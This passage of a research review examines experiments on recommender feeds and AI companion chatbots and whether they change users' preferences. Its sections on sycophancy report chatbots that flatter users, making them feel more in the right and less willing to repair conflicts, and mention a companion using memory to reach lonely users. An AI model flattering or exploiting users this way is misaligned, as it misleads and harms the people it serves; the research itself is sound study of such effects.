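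The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen under each setting. The average post had about 13,200 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,800 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied a smaller share of posts in the algorithmic feed (11 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in the chronological feed), while political activists (27 per cent, compared with 22) and entertainment accounts (52 per cent, compared with 42) supplied larger shares. Conservative posts made up 17 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 15 per cent of the chronological feed, and liberal posts made up 33 and 32 per cent. The algorithmic feed moved people to the right even though it contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues say their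 sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

### A changed preference or a changed menu

The proposed explanation for the one-way effect is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 SD, while switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom they followed. If this explanation is right, people who leave the algorithmic feed still see posts from accounts they found through it, so their attitudes are unlikely to change back.

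People choose which accounts to follow, but a new follow need not reflect a new taste, as with the YouTube channel in Freitas-Groff's example. The list of followed accounts also determines which posts appear in the chronological feed. The researchers compared what participants would have seen in that feed and found that the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. No such difference existed before the experiment. The estimate comes from a small number of people, but it suggests that part of the lasting effect comes from changes in the accounts participants follow rather than changes in the participants themselves.

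The experiment can't show how much of the algorithm's effect persists after it is switched off, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from people who had already chosen the algorithmic feed, who were, for example, slightly younger and less likely to have a college education than the chronological users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The table provides some further evidence for persistence, since after seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it before the experiment.

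A follow-up could switch users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, switch them back, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If attitudes moved back toward where they started only in that half, the altered list was sustaining the change. If the new attitudes persisted in both halves, the users themselves had probably changed.

Even then, a change in ranking might reflect a change in what people believe about the world. Participants ranked the same policy areas by priority, which is close to choosing from a fixed menu, but they had spent seven weeks reading different things. Someone who sees more posts about crime may rank crime higher because she now thinks there is more of it, even though she cares about it no more than before.

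The trial also doesn't show whether the political effect depended on adapting the feed to each user. The algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one in showing more popular posts and in adding posts from accounts that people didn't follow. A feed of popular posts that was the same for everyone might have had the same effect, but no group received one.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of outside reactions, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the attitude change may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. In his view, the algorithm amplified whatever was engaging, which happened to be more conservative at that time, and it might amplify something else elsewhere. This matches reallyeli's simpler alternative to Russell's claim. The experiment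 doesn't test this explanation, because a system that gained from changing people could produce the same survey results. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

### Other experiments on political content

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users of Facebook and Instagram. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms found that resharing amplifies political news and that people see many posts from like-minded sources, but neither had a detectable effect on opinions.

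The Meta experiment corresponds to the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off, and the results agree. Because it didn't test switching the algorithm on, it can't show that Facebook's algorithm had no effect when people first began to use it. The X result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had an effect either, because the platforms carry different content and nobody has published an experiment that switched the algorithm on for Facebook users.

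Experiments that take people off a platform also cut them off from the accounts they follow. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivating it during the 2020 election lowered reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Both findings fit the idea that the accounts people follow sustain their attitudes, but leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their day.

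Most of the evidence from YouTube is about what its recommender offers. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalisation surrounds users with a narrow range of views. In one of these studies, published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to estimate the effect of YouTube's recommender. Automated accounts have no opinions, so they can show how a recommender changes the videos on offer but not whether it changes what users think.

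In a 2025 experiment, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down in X's algorithmic feed, leaving the rest of the feed alone. This changed affective polarisation, which switching the whole algorithm on or off had not. Switching on the algorithm brings more activists but also more entertainment, and their effects may partly cancel out, which could explain the difference. The reranking experiment shows that a ranking rule can affect how people feel about the other party, but not that X's own rule does so or that the effect depends on learning each user's responses.

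### Recommendations as information

Tastes in films are easier to study than political attitudes in one respect, because researchers can randomise the films and use each person as her own comparison. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, did this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films the site would have ranked highest into three groups with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films from the first group. It never recommended those in the second, but the researchers surveyed the user about how good she expected them to be. She encountered films in the third group only by other routes.

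The experiment followed more than 1,000 users for six months. They watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the third group. Asking users about a film raised that rate by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the rate by 1.8 points, to about 3 per cent. Bringing a film to someone's attention therefore seems to explain only a small part of a recommendation's effect. But one survey question is probably a weaker reminder than repeated appearances on the site's front page, so the experiment may understate the effect of exposure.

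The surveys suggest that when users were unsure about a film, recommending it made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It also raised their chance of opening the film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2 per cent. Recommendation more than doubled viewing, seemingly in large part because people learned which films would suit the tastes they already had.

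Learning which films are good could also look like a change in taste. Aridor and colleagues found that people expect similar films to be of similar quality, and that watching one film affects what they expect of others like it. The experiment found no such effect from recommendations that people hadn't acted on. A viewer who enjoys her first Korean thriller may watch five more because she has learned that they are good. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, she watches more because the first one changed her taste. Her viewing history would look the same in both cases, but asking her before each film how good she expected it to be would help distinguish the two explanations.

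### How much of Netflix's viewing comes from recommendations

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) combined an experiment on Netflix with a mathematical model of viewers' choices. The experiment ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, the researchers made one category, such as unscripted shows or films, more prominent by showing titles from it in place of other titles chosen at random.

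The researchers wanted to know what viewers watch instead when a title becomes less visible. If hiding some titles reduces their viewings by 100 and a certain drama gains 20, the "diversion" to that drama is 20 per cent. The researchers also count watching nothing on Netflix that day as diversion.

The model scores each title for each viewer. Like Dean and Morgenstern's, it starts by multiplying the viewer's tastes by the title's attributes. It then adds a bonus if the title is among her recommendations. The researchers fitted the model to the records of about two million US users over 35 days in early 2025, then checked it against the experiment. Predicted and observed diversion had a correlation of 0.86.

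They then used the model to simulate other recommenders. Replacing the current one with the type Netflix used ten years earlier reduced engagement by 4 per cent. Showing everyone the most popular titles reduced it by 12 per cent, and choosing titles at random by 16 per cent. No Netflix user received these alternatives in the experiment, so the figures depend on the model, which the experiment tested only for much smaller changes. Five of the paper's six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company.

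In the model, a viewer who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who isn't. 51 per cent of the difference arises because she was already more likely to watch it, and 42 per cent because Netflix chooses people who respond more strongly to seeing the title. Only 7 per cent is the effect that showing it to anybody would have. This supports Freitas-Groff's view that recommenders mostly serve existing tastes.

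But the model treats a viewer's tastes as a product of everything she has watched so far, including titles she watched because Netflix recommended them. If last month's recommendations gave her a liking for crime documentaries, the model treats it this month as a taste she already had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating the effect of past choices from pre-existing differences. Their breakdown therefore describes what a recommendation adds today, but not how much earlier recommendations contributed to today's tastes.

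### A sleep campaign that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to discourage late-night use. It had 28 celebrities record clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform tested the clips on a random 10 per cent of its users, and Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

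If a user in the treated group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender slightly raised the ranking score of the sleep clips until the user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5 per cent of the treated group received a clip that week, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. The treated group then used the app 14.75 per cent more during those hours, and 2.18 per cent more overall.

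Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. Treated users who never opened the app late at night showed no effect during the campaign, as one would expect.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and so had collected little evidence that they would like it. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. If this is right, only the system's estimate of users' tastes changed, as with the opera lover on the music service.

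The researchers couldn't observe the recommender updating itself, so they looked for signs of updates in users' feeds. Games, anime and sports took up a slightly larger share of treated users' feeds for weeks, while books and cars took up less. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain most. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same, which is evidence against the idea that the clips simply made people fonder of the app.

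Parts of this evidence are weaker. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent of its previous level in the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.9 per cent for games. This is odd if the recommender had discovered an interest in celebrities. Luo and colleagues expected the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

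The platform's ranking also uses the time of day, which suggests another explanation. If the clips led some people to stay up later for a week, they may have formed a habit of watching at that hour, and the recommender may have given them more of what it usually shows then. The researchers reject habit as an explanation because it wouldn't change the feed across so many categories, but a habit of watching at different hours could. Comparing only the videos that each group received at the same hour would help test this.

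The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If the campaign affected only those who received a clip because of it, a single boosted clip in a feed of around 400 videos a day raised their late-night use by about 93 per cent that week. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change, and repeating the experiment on another platform would be more useful than analysing this one further.

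The campaign shows why it is hard to test whether an effect persists. After the sleep clips ended, the recommender still had its records of how people had reacted to them. A lasting difference in use could therefore come from a change in the users, in the system's estimate of them, or in both. On X, the list of followed accounts creates the same problem. To test whether a change persists in the person, researchers would have to reset the recommender's records or study people's choices away from that recommender.

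### Why the results can't be pooled

All these experiments used random assignment, so they pass the first of the four tests. They differ on the others.

| Experiments | Same menu and information? | Does the change last without the system? | What do they show about adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False predicted ratings | Same item, different information | Hardly studied | Made-up ratings also work, so adaptation isn't necessary |
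| Steering a music player | Same random choice of songs, different information about the player | Not tested | Nothing in the listening sessions adapted |
| Switching feeds on X and Meta | Same survey questions, different reading beforehand | No lasting change tested after switching on and then off | Compares with a chronological feed, but the pool or order of posts changes too |
| Reranking hostile posts on X | Same survey questions, different reading beforehand | Unclear | Changes the ranking of one kind of content |
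| Recommending films on MovieLens | Different information, by design | Not tested | Compares equally suitable films with and without a recommendation |
| Changing prominence on Netflix | Different menus | Not tested | Simulates non-adaptive recommenders but doesn't try them |
| Sleep clips | Different menus after the campaign | The campaign ended but the recommender remained | Both groups had an adaptive recommender |

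None of the experiments in the table shows a change in preference in the strict sense, with the menu and the information held fixed. The experiments on false ratings come closest to holding the menu fixed, and the X experiment comes closest to showing a lasting change in people's views. Neither isolates the effect of a system that learns from the individual user.

Converting the results to standard deviations would not make them comparable enough to average, because they measure different things. The sleep campaign raised late-night use, measured in minutes in an app, by 0.057 SD. X's algorithm moved political attitudes, measured by answers to questions about Trump and Ukraine, by 0.12 SD. The second figure is about twice the first, but that ratio has no clear meaning when the outcomes are so different.

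The outcomes also respond to different things. A recommender can double the viewing of a film without changing anyone's taste, or change a taste that never shows up in viewing because the service has nothing to satisfy it. Attitudes to current events depend heavily on recent news, while party loyalty usually takes longer to change. An average over all these outcomes would mostly reflect which ones the researchers had chosen to measure, and a null result on one outcome is little evidence about the others. In the Meta experiment, people spent less time on the platforms while their measured attitudes stayed the same.

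## Randomised trials of AI companions

An AI companion offers conversation rather than a ranked catalogue, so researchers vary what it offers by changing how the chatbot talks. They can make it warmer, give it a memory or have it side with the user, then ask people whether they enjoyed the chat and whether they want another. The first question measures liking and the second measures wanting, and the answers can differ. In some addictions, people keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less.

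### Turning warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large British trial that tested for this pattern. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can inspect and edit, which differed in what they call relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in a lasting bond with the user. The least relationship-seeking version was formal and impersonal.

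A language model turns a message into long lists of numbers and changes them layer by layer before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues trained one extra list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. Adding the vector to the model's numbers at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The vector is first multiplied by a number that sets its strength. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, with (2, 5) for the message and (1, −2) for the vector, a strength of +0.5 would change the message's numbers to (2.5, 4) and a strength of −1 would change them to (1, 7). The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 is the ordinary model.

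The researchers steered the model instead of using written instructions to be warm or cold, which would have been simpler, because a user can undo such instructions by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. When they simulated these requests, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. A separate group of 297 people found that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as the steering strength rose and stayed about equally coherent.

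The steering changed the model's sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. Some of the trial's apparent effects of warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Participants talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions roughly a month later.

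### Liking and wanting over a month

The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging (average over the month) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (average over the month) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (average over the month) | +0.2 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
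| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Only the difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. But the comparison is between warm versions and deliberately cold ones, and leaves out the ordinary model. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median chatbot released in 2025 has a strength of about +0.28, so making a typical chatbot warmer would probably have smaller effects. Too much warmth could even reduce engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship, which all peaked at +0.5. The warmest version put people off somewhat.

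In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end of the month.

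The researchers measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and about 0.9 points a week faster with warm versions than with cold ones. People also felt less and less understood over time, and this decline was steeper with the warm versions.

The rise in sadness is hard to interpret because most of it came in the fourth week, when the conversations ended for good. Someone whose attachment hadn't changed since the third week would probably still have reported more sadness. The ending could also explain why the rise was steeper with the warm versions, whose users had more to lose, but it can't explain the average difference of 6 points, which is better evidence that warmth made people attached.

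The trial also measured behaviour. On the last day, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and offered them a final conversation to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Overall, 44 per cent accepted. Users of warm versions were not significantly more likely to accept than users of cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also accepted. Users of the moderately warm version were the most likely to accept.

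### One extra case per 23 people

Kirk and colleagues then calculated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, using sadness as the measure of wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23 per cent who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more as showing signals of dependency. By itself, that share isn't evidence that liking and wanting had stopped rising and falling together. Wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown this combination by chance.

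The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was more common among people given a warm version than among those given a cold one, with one extra case for every 23 people. That implies rates of roughly 25 per cent and 21 per cent. Discussing personal matters instead of policy also added one case for every 23 people. People who had both a warm version and personal conversations had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who had neither.

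The figure of one in 23 deserves some caution. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking counts as much as a steep one. The test was also one-sided, checking only for an increase, and its p-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. "Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured, because a person could fall into this group by finding the chats a little duller each week and feeling sorry when the study ended, without having any trouble stopping.

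### One conversation and twenty

The 5.8-point difference in the wish for future AI companionship is the trial's most direct evidence of a changed preference. In the single-conversation study, the corresponding difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that repeated contact may create demand for more contact.

The two studies differed in more than the number of conversations. The researchers recruited from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People in the month-long trial answered the question on the day of their last conversation, while people in the other study answered about a month after their only one. The other study found no detectable effect of one conversation a month later, but nobody checked whether the effect of twenty conversations lasts that long, so the trial doesn't meet the test of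 persistence.

All participants answered the same question about future companionship, which nearly holds their options fixed, but they had different information. Those who used a warm version of the chatbot had learned what talking to one is like, and their belief that AI systems are conscious had risen by 4.9 points. A person who suspects that a chatbot has feelings has a new reason to seek its company, even if what she wants from a friend hasn't changed.

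### Loneliness and other people

People felt slightly better straight after a conversation with a warm version of the chatbot, but this benefit shrank over a month of use. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The plausible range for the effect was −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so even a small benefit or harm is unlikely. For social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, the range was −0.02 to +0.10 SD.

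The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After the month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed about the same. This comparison was not randomised either, so Kirk and colleagues suggest only tentatively that emotional conversations may take up time people could spend on something better for them.

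The comparisons so far are between one chatbot and another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a companion with not using one. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

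With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably have detected only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, so it could have missed a noticeable increase or decrease in loneliness. The Replika group had a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46) and after two (1.94 compared with 1.49). By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. The scale measures whether people want company "right now" but not whose company they want, so the higher scores could reflect more interest in other people or in the chatbot.

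Guingrich and Graziano also propose that the more human a companion seems to people, the more it affects their relationships. Those who most wanted company at the start saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually a good one. But the researchers didn't randomise how human Replika seemed, and people who saw it as more human scored no differently on the separate scale of social health. In the British trial, random assignment did make the chatbot seem more like a friend, but social health hardly changed.

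*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject they chose. Everyone was to use it for at least five minutes a day. In the revised version of the paper, neither the voice nor the kind of conversation had an overall effect on the outcomes, which included loneliness and emotional dependence. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) nevertheless cites the trial as evidence that the voice and the kind of conversation both influenced dependence.

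In their account of the trial, Guingrich and Graziano report that people who used the chatbot for longer, whichever version they had, were lonelier, less sociable with other people and more dependent on the chatbot, though the associations were small. The researchers set only a minimum usage time, so people who were already lonely may have chosen to use it longer. The same problem affects studies of people who find AI companions for themselves, including the 12-month study described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

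On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the change of season or the routine of a daily task could have caused these changes.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial, which assigned 296 students in their first term at university to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing short journal entries. The chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as the fellow student, even though the researchers had based its support on findings about good relationships. The setting may partly explain this, because new students are looking for friends and can meet a fellow student in person.

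### Flattery and the wish to return

The warm versions in the British trial also flattered more, so that trial can't show whether warmth or flattery made people attached. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied flattery separately. In two experiments, 1,605 people in the United States imagined being a person in a dispute taken from an online forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers.

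In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot in a live chat of eight turns. The researchers had modified the chatbot to flatter some people and not others. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

After flattery, people felt more strongly that they were in the right, and were less willing to apologise, try to improve matters or change their own behaviour:

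| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the style of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying who seemed to have written it | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In these discussions, willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower on a seven-point scale (plausible range 0.22 to 0.75).

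Every group in these experiments received advice. In the imagined disputes, participants who did not get a flattering reply got one that took the other side, which may have persuaded some to apologise who would not have done so on their own. The experiments therefore show that flattering and unflattering advice lead to different intentions, but not how much either changes people's intentions compared with no advice.

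A lower willingness to apologise may also reflect a change in belief rather than preference. Someone who always apologises when she is at fault won't apologise if a chatbot convinces her that she wasn't. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so part of the effect may come from what the chatbot left out.

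In the preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that training chatbots on user approval will favour flattery.

The flattery experiments asked people immediately after a single exchange whether they wanted to return, but did not record whether anyone did. In the British trial, warm chatbots had their largest advantage in the first conversation and lost almost two-thirds of it by the twentieth. The appeal of flattery may fade in the same way, but these experiments could not test that because no participant used the flattering chatbot more than once.

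The first two experiments also tested whether the effect depends on the reply's style or supposed author. Neither a friendly, human style nor being told that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery from a friend might therefore have the same effect. The concern about AI is more that flattery is so easy to get, since the chatbots tested by Cheng and colleagues affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The result for style doesn't contradict the British trial, because a friendly tone could make someone fond of a chatbot without making its advice more persuasive.

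### Memory without optimisation

None of these trials tested a companion that learns what keeps a particular person talking. In the British trial, each version's warmth stayed the same for the whole month, however its user reacted. The chatbots adapted their replies to each message, but the researchers did not train them to prolong chats or bring users back. The trials therefore show only how people respond to a style that a company might arrive at by maximising engagement.

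The comparison of chatbots with and without memory comes closest to isolating the effect of adaptation. For half of the participants in the British trial, a second language model summarised each conversation, including facts about the participant and their preferences and feelings, and passed the summaries to the chatbot for later sessions. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without.

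Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3.0 points, and AI in general seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points. Warmth alone seems to give some impression of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than the others did.

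Twenty short conversations may be too few for memory to matter. Fabes and colleagues argue that by her five-hundredth exchange, a user is talking to a different chatbot than in her tenth, one that her own messages have helped shape. Their paper is theoretical, so it gives a reason to run longer trials but no evidence about what they would find. The summaries in the British trial also gave the chatbot more to talk about without giving it a goal. A company could use the same summaries to work out when a user is lonely and message her then.

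Researchers could separate the effect of adaptation from that of warmth by pairing participants. Each day, they would make the first person's companion warmer or cooler according to her reactions, and give the second person's companion the same setting. Both people would get the same amount of warmth, but only the first would have a companion that adapted to her. If she became more attached than the second person, the adaptation would be the likely cause.

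### Why the trials disagree about wanting

Across the trials, a few weeks of assigned use generally had little average effect on loneliness, at least compared with using a different chatbot or playing a word game. The results seem to conflict on whether people want more. In the British trial, warmth increased the wish for AI companionship. But when Guingrich and Graziano contacted people four weeks after their trial, only 14 of the 65 who replied from the Replika group had used it at all since the trial, and six were still using it. Of the 65 who replied from the word-game group, 40 had played since the trial and 26 were still playing.

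This is evidence against companions being unusually habit-forming for people who didn't seek them out. It also suggests that habits don't depend on adaptation, since Wordle gives everybody the same puzzle each day. But word games are a demanding comparison, because many people like them, they take a few minutes, and friends compare scores.

Two older studies that Guingrich and Graziano review have results in between. In a 2021 study, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and liked it less over time, much as users of the warm versions did. In a five-week trial from 2025, Chandra and colleagues randomly assigned 89 people to talk to chatbots about personal matters and 60 to carry on as usual. The chatbot group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them, and also grew fonder of spending time with other people.

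| Trial | Comparison | Planned contact | When the researchers asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the same chatbot | 20 chats, 100 to 200 minutes in all | Up to the last day |
| Fang and colleagues | The same chatbot with a different voice or subject | At least 140 minutes over 28 days | During the four weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | At least 210 minutes over 21 days | Weekly, and four weeks after the end |
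| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A chatbot that did not flatter | One chat of eight turns | Straight after the chat |

The different comparisons could account for much of the disagreement. A warm chatbot can make people want AI companionship more than a cold one does, even if most of its users would choose a crossword instead. The trials also measured different outcomes. Saying on the last day of a paid study that you might seek out an AI companion commits you to nothing, whereas opening Replika a month later takes time from something else. The larger British sample could also detect a difference of a few points that a trial of 155 people would have missed.

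Most participants in these trials probably would not have sought out a companion themselves. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 people in the Replika group who were lonelier and had more mental health problems and lower self-esteem with the other 47, and found no significant difference in how much the chatbot seemed to affect their relationships. But 31 people are too few to rule out serious effects that occur in one user in a hundred.

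The largest planned minimum in the table, 210 minutes over three weeks, is also small compared with heavy use. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours a day would exceed that total on the second day.

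## Usage records, audits, surveys and case reports

Companies' records cover people the companion trials missed, such as those who talk to a chatbot for hours or have used the same music service for ten years. But these people chose the system and how much to use it, so the records don't show what they would have done without the system.

### Two explanations for one log

Suppose a film service recommends one crime documentary a month to each of 100 new users. After two months, its log looks like this:

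| | Watched the second | Skipped the second |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the first | 16 | 4 |
| Skipped the first | 4 | 76 |

Perhaps nobody's taste changed. Twenty-five of the users could be fans who watch four out of every five crime documentaries they are offered, while the other 75 never watch any. Twenty fans would then watch in the first month. In the second month, 16 of those 20 would watch again, along with four of the five fans who didn't watch in the first month.

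Or perhaps everyone began with the same mild interest, a 20 per cent chance of watching. Watching the first documentary raised that chance to 80 per cent, and skipping it lowered it to 5 per cent. Of 100 people, 20 would also watch in the first month under this explanation. Of those 20, 16 would watch again, and four of the 80 who skipped the first documentary would start watching.

The service discovered an existing taste if the first explanation is right, but changed everybody's taste if the second is. The log is identical either way, and total viewing is 20 in both months, so a company that tracked only totals would notice no change. More months of data wouldn't show which explanation is right, because someone can always write a rule for how viewing changes taste that fits the longer log too. An experiment could distinguish them. Researchers could pay 100 randomly chosen people to watch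 the first documentary. About 20 would then choose the second if tastes are fixed, and about 80 if watching creates the taste.

Engineers who model changing tastes often choose one of these explanations in advance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a recommender that attributes shifts in preference to events it can't observe, such as a pregnancy. They acknowledge that earlier consumption may also affect preferences, but leave it out of the model, partly because its influence is hard to infer from interactions alone. They also judge that influence relatively weak and report that the simpler model performed better. However, both explanations of the documentary log predict the log equally well.

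### Diversity on music, film and news services

Diversity of consumption is easier to measure than taste, so researchers have used it to look for narrowing over long periods. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson et al., 2020) measured how similar the songs each user played were to one another. Recommended listening was less diverse than listening users chose themselves. Users whose listening became more diverse over time also moved away from recommendations.

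This could mean that recommendations narrow people's listening, but the same pattern could appear even if they had no effect on taste. Someone who wants three hours of quiet piano while she works may let the service choose, then search for music herself after a friend takes her to a jazz club. Her listening would become more diverse as her use of recommendations fell.

*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014) compared users of the film site MovieLens who followed recommendations with users who ignored them. Over 21 months, the films each group watched became slightly less diverse, but the change was smaller among users who followed recommendations. This counts against the idea that following recommendations causes most of the narrowing. But users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with.

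In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner describe longitudinal studies of news as rare. Their own small randomised experiment found no significant change in topic preferences, but its two sessions were only 48 hours apart and 34 of its 200 participants dropped out between them.

Individual and collective diversity can also move in opposite directions. If a bookshop persuades every customer to add the same bestseller to her usual reading, each customer reads more widely, but their reading becomes more alike. Some studies have found this pattern, known as the diversity paradox. A randomised experiment with podcasts on Spotify found the reverse. Each person's listening narrowed, while listening across the service became more varied.

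### Repeated retraining

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated how diversity changes when a company keeps retraining its recommender on choices the recommender has influenced. They started from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of Last.fm, a music service, and simulated two years of choices under eight recommenders, retraining each one every month.

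At each choice, a simulated user picked from the recommender's top 20 items with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user chose without the recommender from a mixture of generally popular items, items they had often consumed before, and unfamiliar ones. The researchers ran the simulation with η at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

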